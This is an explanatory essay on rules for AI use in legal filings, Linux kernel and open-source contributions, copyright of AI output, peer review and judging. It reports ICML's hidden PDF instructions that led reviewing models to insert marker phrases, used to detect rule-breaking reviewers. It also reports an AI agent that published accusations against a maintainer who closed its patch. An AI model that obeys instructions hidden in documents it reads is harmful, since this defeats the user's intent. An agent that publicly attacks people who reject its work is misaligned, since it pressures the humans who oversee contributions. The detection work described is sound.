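Some courts have adopted rules specifically for AI. In May 2023, within days of the news about *Mata*, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, began requiring every lawyer who appeared before him to certify either that no generative AI would draft any part of a filing or that a person would check whatever it drafted against print sources or a traditional database. Starr argued that lawyers swear an oath to uphold the law while AI systems do not, and that these systems are prone to invention and bias. His district later adopted a local rule requiring lawyers to disclose on the first page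 of a brief that they used generative AI to prepare it. Canada's Federal Court also requires a declaration if AI generated any of the content, but not if it only suggested changes to what a person had written.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate much like Starr's and then dropped it. According to Elrod, thirteen judges, professors and lawyers sent in comments, and many of them said that existing rules already required accurate filings. A committee of three judges agreed, and the court posted a reminder on its website instead. A lawyer in Dallas may therefore have to declare AI use in the trial court but not on appeal.

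A declaration does have advantages. It reminds a lawyer to check the work just before filing, and it shows the judge and the opponent where to look harder. It is also easier to prove that a declaration was false than that an inquiry was unreasonable, so a dishonest lawyer has more to lose.

But a declaration adds nothing to a lawyer's existing duty, which covers errors from any source. Courts must decide how much use of AI requires a declaration, and this is becoming harder now that the main legal databases and search engines have AI built in. The staff in the Oregon appeal thought they were copying from an ordinary website. Declarations may also bring suspicion on careful lawyers who admit to using AI, as many authors fear they do at journals.

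Elrod listed eleven cases of invented material from trial courts in the Fifth Circuit, one of them from Starr's district in November 2025. So a declaration rule does not stop everyone, but eleven cases are far too few to compare districts.

The certificate that the Fifth Circuit rejected would have done little in a case like *LNU*. The lawyers there believed that their firm's AI ban was working, so they could have certified in good faith that nobody had used AI. They could not, however, have certified that a lawyer had read every case in the brief. That wording would cover human and machine errors alike, without requiring anyone to decide what counts as AI. Rule 11 already implies this requirement, but the lawyers in these cases had signed under rules of that kind without reading what they cited. Some of them might have stopped if they had been required to certify the reading explicitly.

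## Certifying where code comes from: open-source licences and AI tools

While a lawyer who signs a brief vouches mainly for what it says, a programmer who signs off on a patch vouches for the right to contribute the code under an open-source licence. Programmers who use language models find this hard to promise because they cannot see which existing code the output draws on. In the United States, it is also doubtful whether anyone owns the output.

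### What a licence needs from a contributor

The person who writes code, or their employer, normally owns the copyright in it from the moment it is written. Nobody else may copy, change or distribute the code without permission. An open-source licence gives everyone that permission in advance, on conditions. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little more than keeping the copyright notice. Copyleft licences also require anyone who distributes a changed version to release it under the same licence. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

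A project can license only what its contributors had the right to give it. If a programmer pastes in a function that belongs to a former employer, the project's licence does not apply to that function, and everyone who distributes the software may be infringing the employer's copyright without knowing it. Thousands of people and companies own parts of the Linux kernel, so no single owner can vouch for all of it. In 2003 the SCO Group sued IBM, claiming among other things that IBM had put Unix code into Linux, and the litigation lasted eighteen years. In 2004 the kernel's developers began asking for a statement of origin with every patch.

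That statement is the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which many other projects have since adopted. Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* describes it as a short affirmation that each developer makes when contributing code. The developer makes it by adding a line to the patch that reads "Signed-off-by", followed by a name and an email address. The text has four clauses, which OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin* reproduces for contributors to an email program. The contributor certifies (a), (b) or (c), and accepts (d):

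- (a) The contributor created the work "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- (b) The work builds on earlier work which, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence that allows submitting it, with any changes, under the same licence.
- (c) Someone else who certified (a), (b) or (c) provided the work directly, and the contributor has not changed it.
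- (d) The contribution and the sign-off are public, and the project may keep and redistribute the record indefinitely.

Clause (c) lets people pass on a patch they did not write. A patch usually goes through several maintainers on its way into the kernel, and each adds a sign-off, so the permanent record shows who vouched for the code at each step. The kernel does not accept anonymous sign-offs. The certificate does not cover whether the code works. It sets no penalty, but a contributor who signs falsely risks a copyright claim and the loss of the maintainers' trust. The project can at least show that it asked contributors to certify where their code came from.

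### What the kernel lets an assistant do

The Linux kernel documentation says AI agents must not sign off on code because only humans can legally make the certification. The human who submits the code must also check that it complies with the kernel's licence.

The kernel documentation now sets further rules for assistants that look for bugs. The assistant should try to trigger the bug, write a fix and test it, then save the fix with a description but no sign-off, which only a person may add. It must report anything it could not build or test and leave the result to the person who will report the bug, because it "must never send anything itself".

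Some of these instructions are meant for coding assistants as well as their users. An assistant can read a project's documentation before it starts work, so maintainers can put rules there. An assistant that follows them will leave out the sign-off even if its user has never heard of the DCO, but a user can override the rules by giving the assistant different instructions.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* says that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. The guidelines apply when a tool, rather than anyone in the chain of sign-offs, created a "meaningful amount" of the content. Spelling corrections, automatic completion of names and reformatting don't count, but a new function from a chatbot does, as does a patch description that a tool has translated from another language. Individual maintainers may treat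 such a patch like any other, ask for extra tests, ask how the model was trained, or reject the patch, so the same patch could be treated differently in different parts of the kernel.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, came under these rules himself in October 2026, when he posted ten patches to speed up reads of a file that many processors are using. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that appears only when parallel operations happen in a certain order, and Torvalds handed the work to a developer who had already worked on the same bottleneck.

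Reviewers could take their objections to a person who understood the code well enough to decide what to do about them, which is the purpose of the kernel's rules. But a programmer who directs a model and writes little of the code still has to decide whether they can truthfully certify that it was "created in whole or in part by me".

### The end of the "Assisted-by" tag

The kernel also had a disclosure rule, which is now largely gone. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers agreed at their annual summit in 2025 that contributors should disclose their use of AI tools and that purely machine-generated submissions were not welcome. The documentation for Linux 7.0 called for an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version.

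Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled on the developers' mailing list that the tag included the model's name so that, if a court ruled against that model on copyright, developers could find the changes it might have tainted. They could also use the name to find changes made with a model that turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He would not guess whether either use would ever matter.

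Christian Brauner, another maintainer, objected that the tags gave AI companies free advertising in the kernel's history. In July 2026 Corbet circulated Brauner's patch to shorten the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before accepting patches. The shorter form soon replaced the longer one in the documentation. This removed the advertising, but the tags also lost their legal purpose, because without the model's name they can't be used to find which changes came from a particular model.

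The tag could still help reviewers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, said he wanted only a "signal" that a model was involved so that he could review the patch accordingly. He added that he could ask anyone he suspected of leaving out the tag. But Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October he supported dropping it.

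Contributors were mostly ignoring the rule to tag changes made with AI. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test release, about 10%, carried the tag. The maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90% of contributors were using language models. If that held for patches too, the tag was missing from roughly eight in nine of the patches that should have had it. Some contributors had not read the rule, and others feared a backlash. Corbet told the 2026 summit, held in Prague on 8 October, that the project should enforce the rule or drop it, and the summit agreed to drop it.

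The change had not yet gone through on 16 October, according to Linuxiac, but by early November the Linux kernel documentation on AI assistants no longer had a section on the tag. Under the guidelines on tool-generated content, contributors are still asked to be open about where the content came from, and the suggestion at the summit was to do this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers would then have the information when they decide on the patches. People who want to trace a line of code years later would have to search old emails, although with one patch in ten tagged, they would not have learned much from the tags either.

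The developer Laurent Pinchart argued that the kernel project still needed to set expectations about AI even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that nobody makes rules against using a tool such as a compiler, which turns human-readable code into instructions for a processor. Torvalds (2025) had already argued that the rules should not treat AI as special and should require only that people say how they used any tool.

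### Projects that refuse AI-generated code

Other projects concluded that nobody could honestly sign for such code. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of Linux that users largely build from source code, banned contributions created with the help of AI language tools. It cited copyright, quality and ethical concerns, and said it could reconsider the ban for a tool that did not raise them. The rule covered work on Gentoo itself, not the thousands of outside programs it packages.

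NetBSD, an operating system under a permissive licence, followed a month later. Its guidelines told developers to presume that code from a language model was "tainted" and not to add it without written approval from the core team. Programmers have long used the word for code that might be subject to someone else's rights because of its origin. This is a particular concern for a permissively licensed project, because accidentally included GPL code could impose obligations on companies that chose NetBSD to avoid them.

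QEMU, a program that imitates one computer inside another, tied its ban on AI output directly to the DCO in June 2025. It argued that contributors have to understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit, and that this status is unsettled for a language model's output. Even a model trained entirely on open-source code would have learned from code under conflicting licences. QEMU therefore asked contributors not to include AI output in patches, but let them use AI to research a programming interface or find a bug.

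Fedora, another version of Linux, took the opposite course in October 2025 with a policy that allows AI help and holds the contributor fully accountable for the result. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, regards the kernel as the exception and believes most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. She gives no count, and Fedora is at least one other project that allows them.

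Two projects can therefore use the same certificate and reach opposite conclusions about the same patch. A ban is easier to state than the kernel's rule because maintainers don't have to judge how well someone understands a patch, but it is no easier to enforce. In January 2026, during an argument about low-quality AI patches, Torvalds said that the people who send them do not label them.

### Can anyone truthfully certify a model's output?

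The case against signing rests on the wording of each clause in the certificate. Clause (c) does not apply, because it requires another person to have certified the code, and a model cannot certify anything. Clause (b) requires the contributor to know of an earlier work and have some belief about its licence, but a model's user usually has no idea which works, if any, a given function draws on. The remaining option is clause (a), which requires that the contributor created the code at least in part and has the right to submit it.

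The clause sets no minimum share for "in part", and on this point it is more generous than most journal authorship rules. Somebody who designed the function, rejected two drafts and rewrote the error handling can fairly claim to have created part of the code, but somebody who typed one sentence and pasted the answer has a weak claim and may be asserting something false.

The right to submit the code is harder to certify. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and if the function matches somebody's protected code closely enough, the contributor has no such right. A defender of signing can answer that humans also copy by accident. Programmers remember other people's code from years of work, and the DCO has never required them to prove that they haven't reproduced any of it.

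That answer is only partly convincing. Programmers at least know where they have worked and what they have read, and can stay away from tasks too close to a former employer's code. Users of a model have no comparable knowledge of its training. The words "to the best of my knowledge" qualify clause (b) but not clause (a). Read strictly, clause (a) requires signers to assert a right outright, but those who have relied on a model are really asserting that infringement is unlikely.

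Torvalds's comparison with a compiler works well for competence, but it is also weak on copyright. GCC, the compiler traditionally used to build Linux, adds small pieces of its own code to the programs it produces. GCC is under the GPL, so its owners wrote an exception that lets people distribute those programs on terms of their choice. Nobody can write an equivalent exception for a language model, because the code it learned from belongs to a great many people. The company that sells the model can give up only its own claims to the output.

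How much this matters depends on how often a model's output is close enough to existing code to infringe. The risk is probably small for a ten-line fix to a particular driver, since there is little room to copy anything and the surrounding code largely determines the fix. It is larger for a whole module that does something many programs already do. The kernel's documentation doesn't distinguish between these cases and leaves the judgement to the signer, who may refuse to sign when the code's origin looks doubtful.

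### If nobody owns the code

Even if AI output copies nobody's work, US law may give it no copyright owner. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with the US Copyright Office and listed a program he called the Creativity Machine as its only author. The office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges observed that the act bases the length of a copyright on the author's life and requires a signature to transfer it, which makes no sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

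Thaler's case has little bearing on ordinary programming, since he had named no human author. The Copyright Office addressed work that combines human and AI contributions in a January 2025 report on AI and copyrightability. It concluded that, with the tools then available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the output to make them its author. A person can still hold copyright in their own text that remains visible in the output, in creative changes they make to it, and in a creative selection or arrangement of the pieces. The office decides case by case, and its view does not bind courts.

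The lack of copyright in code barely affects a contributor's ability to sign, since open-source projects have long accepted public-domain material, which nobody can object to their using. It affects copyleft licences more, because they can be enforced only where someone owns a copyright. Anyone who breaks the GPL's conditions loses permission to copy the code, and the owner can sue. Where nobody owns the code, nobody needs permission, so the condition to share changes under the same licence can't be enforced. Permissive licences are less affected because they set so few conditions.

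LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, takes the argument much further. It points out that the Copyright Office tells applicants to claim only the parts a human wrote, and argues that once the tag is gone, nobody can tell those parts from the rest. It concludes that nobody will be able to enforce the GPL on Linux and companies will be free to make it proprietary.

A company that copies the Linux kernel also copies decades of code that people wrote before language models existed, and copyright still protects that code. Copyright exists without registration, although the owner of an American work must register it before suing. Protection is less certain for new, self-contained parts. If a model wrote nearly all of a driver in 2026, its developer might struggle to stop a company from using that driver alone in a closed product, and would have to show which lines a person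 had written. Keeping drafts and prompts would help a contributor show this, whether or not the code carries a tag disclosing AI use.

### The chardet rewrite

A 2026 dispute over chardet, a small Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, raised both the questions of origin and ownership. Mark Pilgrim wrote chardet in 2006 as a translation of Mozilla code and released it under the LGPL, a milder copyleft licence intended mainly for libraries. Dan Blanchard has maintained it for more than a decade. Changing the licence of such a project normally requires the consent of every contributor, as *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) explains, and for old projects that is nearly impossible to get.

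In early March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 of chardet under the MIT licence. He had used Claude Code to rewrite the whole library, and the release note, quoted on Willison's blog, described a "ground-up" rewrite with the same package name and public interface. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes the dispute that followed over whether a language model is a legitimate way to remove copyleft conditions from code.

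robin_reala's *Original chardet author disputes maintainers' relicensing claim as LGPL violation* quotes Pilgrim as saying that the maintainers "have no such right", because modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL. He also argued that they knew the old code well. In a traditional "clean room" rewrite, one team describes what a program does, and a second team that has never seen the original code writes a new program from the description.

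Blanchard's side had evidence that the new code was not a modified version of the old. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* reports that he ran a plagiarism detector, which found an average similarity of 0.04% with the earlier code, and that he published his design documents and plans. Ronacher (2026), a developer who admits he had wanted chardet's licence changed for years, says that Blanchard pointed the model only at the library's interface and tests.

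The dispute under the DCO is whether clause (a) or clause (b) describes the new version. Blanchard could choose the licence if he created the new version, as clause (a) requires, but could submit it only under the old licence if it builds on the old code, which clause (b) covers. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, saw no basis for requiring the LGPL. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in late March, he noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified copyrightable expression from earlier versions in the new one.

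Fontana's point seems decisive. Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, so a rewrite infringes only if it copies the original's protected expression. A clean room is one way to prove that nothing was copied, but the law does not require one. Blanchard knew the old code and Claude had probably seen it in training. Those are reasons to look hard for copying, but they are not copying in themselves. A similarity score of 0.04% does not completely rule out copying, since a program can reuse another's structure with different text, but critics would need to identify the structure that Blanchard's version took.

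Blanchard's position also has a weakness, because the more of the new version Claude wrote, the less copyright Blanchard has in it, and the less anyone needs the permission his MIT licence grants. His design choices may give him some rights, but his claim that the new version contains none of the old authors' code does not establish that he wrote any of it himself.

ShiftMag accepts the rewrite but objects to releasing it under the chardet name. Users who updated chardet received a different program with a different licence, and ShiftMag thinks Blanchard should have released it as a separate project. That criticism is fair whatever a court would decide about copying, and it would apply equally if he had written every line himself.

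The chardet case matters for other projects because rewriting a library used to take months, which protected copyleft code almost as well as the licence did. Ronacher points out that reimplementing software keeps getting cheaper. A company that dislikes a copyleft licence may soon find it easier to have a model write a replacement than to negotiate or comply.

### A contributor nobody can find

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project required a human who understood each change and had set that task aside for newcomers to learn on. The agent then published a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and speculated about his motives. The person running the agent later contacted Shambaugh but stayed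 anonymous.

A rule that requires a responsible person excludes any submission without one, so Shambaugh could apply it without reading the patch or showing that the code was bad. The DCO would have given the same result if the project had checked who signed, since an agent can add a sign-off line itself. Without that check, the project could have accepted a sign-off from a contributor who does not exist.

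The agent had an operator, who chose to run it and could have stopped it. GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, allows automated accounts only if a human sets them up and accepts responsibility for what they do. Someone was therefore accountable under GitHub's rules, but the maintainer had no way to reach them. If matplotlib blocked the account, the operator could open another. The kernel's refusal of anonymous sign-offs solves this problem better than any rule about AI, because it makes a contributor's standing depend on an identity that takes time to build and is worth keeping.

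A contributor's name on a patch does not prove that they understand it. Someone could put their own name on everything an agent produces and forward it unread, which would satisfy a rule about who sends patches but defeat its purpose. Maintainers can discover this only by asking questions about the patch, which is why the kernel's guidelines tell contributors to be ready for them.

### What the AI companies promise

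The companies that sell these models also require customers to have a human review some of their output. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy requires a qualified professional to review output before it reaches consumers in fields such as law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and journalism. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. They also forbid automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, housing and policing without human review. Neither company's policy requires a qualified programmer to review ordinary code, so the kernel's rules are stricter on this point.

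The contracts for AI tools leave the signer responsible for the certificate of origin. OpenAI's terms for individuals give the user the company's rights in the output, "if any". Under these terms, users should check the output before relying on it, the service comes without any warranty, and the company's total liability is limited to the greater of $100 and what the user paid over the previous twelve months.

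Both companies give business customers more protection, promising to defend them, with exceptions, against claims that the output infringes someone's copyright. OpenAI's exceptions include cases in which the customer should have known about the infringement or has modified the output. Open-source contributors routinely modify output, and their projects invite others to modify it too. The promise also covers only the customer. If a company's engineer submits infringing AI-generated code to Linux, the AI company may defend the engineer's employer, but the kernel's other developers and its distributors have only the engineer's sign-off.

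## Judging other people's work: peer review, grant assessment and court decisions

Authors answer to editors, grant applicants to funders, and lawyers to judges. Editors, funders and judges also have long documents to read and reports to write, and many of them, or their advisers, now use AI. They are evaluators, people whose judgement decides what happens to someone else, such as whether a journal publishes a paper or a prisoner gets a new trial.

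When an evaluator relies on faulty AI output, the harm usually falls on someone else. A lawyer who files invented cases risks a fine, but a peer reviewer who pastes in a chatbot's mistaken criticism may face no consequences, while the author loses a publication. Reviewers are usually anonymous to the people they assess, and in the United States a litigant generally cannot sue a judge for damages over a ruling. Because evaluators are hard to punish afterwards, rules on what they may delegate to AI are especially important.

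### Confidentiality and judgement

Institutions have two main reasons for keeping AI out of evaluation. The first is confidentiality, because applicants trust funders with unpublished ideas, and a reviewer who pastes an application into a public chatbot passes those ideas to a company that may store them. The second is the view that institutions owe the people they judge a human decision, so an AI should not make it even if confidentiality is protected.

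Secure software can meet a confidentiality requirement, which restricts where a document may go, but it doesn't address the argument from judgement, which restricts what an AI may do with the document. A reviewer who has a model on an offline laptop score a proposal discloses nothing but still delegates the judgement. Asking ChatGPT to correct the grammar of a paragraph that quotes the proposal breaches confidentiality, even though the reviewer delegates no judgement.

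The early rules were based almost entirely on concerns about confidentiality. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) forbids reviewers to use AI to analyse applications or write critiques of them. The agency argued that a reviewer would have to give the tool detailed information about the application, with no guarantee of where that information would go. Reviewers must sign an agreement that includes the ban. NIH may allow technology that a reviewer needs for accessibility if the reviewer reports it beforehand.

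NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) forbids reviewers to upload any part of a proposal to "non-approved" AI tools. The agency treats anything uploaded to a tool outside its own firewall as entering the public domain. *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* (Taylor, 2023) reported that NSF had not approved any tools at the time, but the wording lets it do so later without changing the rule. Confidentiality was also the leading reason medical journals restricted reviewers' use of AI, according to a study reported by AJMC, a health-care journal. In that study, 32% of the journals allowed limited use.

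In 2023, using a capable model nearly always meant sending text to an outside company, so confidentiality was reason enough to bar reviewers from using one. Reviewers can now run useful models on their own computers, and universities can buy services whose contracts forbid the provider to store or train on what users enter. A funder that wants reviewers to judge the applications themselves therefore has to say so separately.

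In March 2026, the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, published *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*. It sets out two principles, "non-delegation of the evaluation task" and confidentiality, and applies each to a list of reviewers' questions. A reviewer may use an AI system on a university's internal computers if contracts rule out storage, training and unauthorised access, but may not have it evaluate the proposal.

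### What a reviewer may hand over

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* leaves most of the detail to each journal. Reviewers must follow the journal's policy or ask permission, keep the manuscript confidential, disclose any AI use and make sure the output is valid. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* holds editors to the same limit on uploading manuscripts, unless the authors have given explicit permission. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also had a disclosure rule and a responsibility rule for its 2026 reviewers. None of this guidance requires a person to make the judgement itself.

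Institutions differ on whether people may use AI for the tasks that lead up to a judgment. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran two policies side by side in 2026. Policy A barred reviewers from using language models. Policy B let them use a model to help understand a paper, find related work and polish the review, provided that the tool did not train on the paper and kept it only for a limited time. The Australian Research Council (ARC) banned all AI use by assessors in 2023 but now permits it for help with language only (ARC, 2026).

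| Task | ICML, Policy B | ERC | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing the reviewer's own text | Allowed | Allowed, without proposal text or personal data | Allowed, without application material in public tools |
| Searching for related work | Allowed | Allowed, without proposal text in external tools | Not allowed |
| Explaining a difficult passage | Allowed | Not allowed, on a strict reading | Not allowed |
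| Summarising the work | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Listing strengths and weaknesses | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Drafting the review or scoring the work | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

All three forbid summaries, even though a summary contains no verdict. The ERC argues that understanding the whole proposal is a core part of the reviewer's job, and a reviewer who reads only a summary is assessing something the applicant did not write. Summarizing also requires choosing what matters, and if the summary leaves out a weak control experiment, the reviewer will not know to ask about it.

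ICML lets reviewers ask a model to explain parts of a paper but not to summarise the whole. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because the answers to ten clarifying questions can amount to a summary. ICML's requirement that reviewers read the entire body of the paper protects authors more, although it is also hard to check.

The ERC also forbids reviewers to have AI write a first draft for them to revise, because a first draft already contains judgements. Reviewers who have written their main ideas as bullet points may have a secure tool expand them into paragraphs if it adds no new judgements, although the ERC would rather receive the bullet points. This rule is more practical than a ban on all AI drafting, since a panel needs the reviewer's opinion and does not care much about the prose.

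Under the Swiss National Science Foundation's *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews*, reviewers first form their own opinion and may then use AI to polish the text or search the literature, as long as they disclose it. Germany's main research funder, the DFG, goes further. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Review Process* (2026) announced that from 16 April reviewers could use AI in a supporting role if the system was secure. They must review its output critically, declare the use when they submit, and take full responsibility for the content.

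Other funders permit less. UKRI lets assessors use AI only to refine their language, not to understand, summarise or evaluate an application. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) also allows help with wording, but its *Revised policy on use of generative artificial intelligence in grant applications* (2026) requires reviewers to rely on their own expertise when evaluating and scoring.

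ARC removes an assessment as soon as it suspects inappropriate AI use, before any finding of misconduct, and can impose further penalties after an investigation. This protects the applicant quickly, but a false suspicion could deprive the applicant of an honest assessment and harm the assessor's reputation. UKRI can indefinitely bar a person from reviewing for it if it upholds an allegation of misconduct against them.

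### The reviewers ICML caught

ICML's organisers adopted two policies on AI use in reviewing because their reviewers disagreed sharply. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys of past reviewers. In the second, which had 74 responses, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. About half said that, as authors, they would have insisted that no reviewer use AI on their papers. The organisers then matched papers and reviewers according to these preferences, and nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy (Policy B) had to review under the ban (Policy A).

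To find out who broke Policy A, the organisers hid text in the PDF of every submission that a person reading it would not see. They used this text to instruct any language model that read the file to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The chance of picking a given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review containing both was almost certainly a model's work. Staff also checked every flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text.

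*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML's organisers detected AI use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use it. The organisers deleted these reviews and removed from the pool 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged. ICML requires authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer for each submission, and 398 of the people caught had been nominated this way. The conference rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated, about 2% of all submissions, without considering the papers' merits.

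The organisers punished a broken agreement, and said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. This made the case simple, as an invented citation does in court. The penalty also fell on co-authors, which is harder to justify. They had nominated the reviewer, but reviewing is confidential, so they had no proper way to check how the reviewer was doing it. Losing a paper is one of the few penalties a conference can impose that a reviewer would notice. Barring the reviewer from submitting the following year would have put more of the penalty on the person who broke the rule.

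*AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly from the case that peer review breaks down when readers can no longer trace a judgement to a person. Most journals and conferences already hide reviewers' names from authors, so authors could not do this before AI either. Editors can, and an undeclared AI review damages the relationship between editor and reviewer.

### How much reviewing AI already does

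The flagged reviews made up about 1% of all reviews at ICML, but this is a minimum for AI use. The hidden text worked only if a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and copied the output largely unchanged. Most models followed the hidden instructions in more than 80% of tests. The method became public early in the review period, and reviewers who knew about it could easily avoid it. The 1% also excludes anyone working under Policy B.

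Other estimates are much higher. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-text detection software, estimated that AI had written about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026. In a survey of roughly 1,600 academics in 111 countries, more than half said they had used AI while peer reviewing, and nearly a quarter had increased their use in the past year, according to Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*. That use could have been anything from a grammar check to a complete review, and ICLR allowed AI use with disclosure, so neither figure measures cheating. But they suggest that authors now commonly receive fully AI-written reviews.

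Rules that allow polishing with AI are also harder to enforce, because a polished review and a generated one can look alike. About 70% of the reviewers ICML surveyed expected to use AI to polish their text, and about 40% said a ban on writing help would hamper them. The organisers therefore allowed polishing under Policy B, knowing that AI-text detectors could then no longer show a violation.

### What funders let themselves do

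In June 2026 the Research Funders Policy Group, a group of British funders that includes UKRI, Wellcome and Cancer Research UK, revised its *Funders joint statement*. The group tells reviewers not to enter confidential applications into generative AI tools to develop their reviews. The funders themselves may process the same applications with AI tools that they have assessed for security. They say that final decisions rest on human oversight and that they do not use generative AI to make them.

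Treating reviewers and staff differently makes sense if the only concern is confidentiality, because a funder can check its own software but not a reviewer's. The difference is harder to justify if the concern is judgement, since staff who process applications can also influence the outcome. *Navigating AI in funding* (2026), by DORA, a group that campaigns to improve research assessment, reports that funders distinguish low-risk administrative uses from high-risk evaluative ones. Tagging applications by subject sounds administrative, but the tags may determine which experts read them.

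A tool that screens out applications is clearly evaluating them. In December 2025 Inside Higher Ed (2025) quoted an NSF memo under which programme officers were expected to "maximize their use of available automated merit review tools", especially those that identify proposals to return without review. Returning a proposal unread is a decision on it. An officer may confirm that decision, but one told to use the tool as much as possible is unlikely to overrule it often. "Human oversight" in the British statement could cover anything from a panel that reads every proposal to an official who approves a ranked list, so the funders should say which they mean.

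### What judges may delegate

Confidentiality matters less in court than in peer review, because most of what lawyers file is public. Judges still handle sealed material, and under the English guidance, they should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world. But the main question for courts is how much of a judge's work an AI may do.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) relies mostly on making judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. It says they "must always read the underlying documents". It lists summarising large amounts of text as a potentially useful task for AI, although the summary needs checking. It recommends against using AI for legal research that the judge cannot verify independently. It also recommends against using it for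 legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning".

An English judge may therefore use AI summaries, but an ERC reviewer may not. This is partly because the judge must read the documents anyway, so the summary helps the judge remember or navigate them. Judges also give reasons in public, and the losing side has a lawyer looking for mistakes and often a right of appeal. Few rejected grant applicants have anything comparable. However, the English guidance does not generally require judges to disclose using AI to help prepare a judgment, which makes it harder for the losing side to know where to look for mistakes.

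Its objection to AI analysis is also practical, so it may weaken as models improve. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales expects AI to reach every part of judges' work and to deliver justice faster and at more proportionate cost.

The US federal courts have interim guidance on AI, dated 31 July 2025. It cautions judges against delegating "core judicial functions", including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution over new legal questions, according to a letter to the Senate (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). Users should verify everything an AI generates, and both they and whoever approves the use remain accountable. They should also consider whether to disclose AI use, but the guidance does not require it. New York's state courts adopted their own interim policy in October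 2025, and their chief administrative judge stressed that AI is not designed to replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025).

Practice varies widely between judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. One in three respondents permitted AI in their chambers, and one in four had no official policy. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer, so these shares are rough. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told MLex (*How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*) that the federal courts had no common standards and were "operating on an ad hoc basis".

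Some judges are experimenting with AI for tasks closer to the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) mentions jury instructions, summaries of a case's history and questions to ask at hearings. Leaving out a question can decide a case, just as a wrong answer can. One magistrate judge in Florida used an AI tool during a hearing to research a point that had come up.

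The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the tools themselves. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from rulings, are excluded. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The Act's preamble says the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", but a preamble guides how courts interpret a law and creates no duty by itself. The Act therefore mostly controls how AI may assist judges and leaves the ban on replacing them to other law.

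### Two withdrawn rulings

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. The first, Julien Neals in New Jersey, was handling a securities lawsuit over the drug company CorMedix. According to Neals (2025), a law school intern in his chambers used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, breaching both the chambers' policy and the law school's. An early draft went onto the public docket on 30 June, before it had been through the usual checks. The company's lawyers pointed out the mistakes in a letter on 22 July, and Neals removed the ruling.

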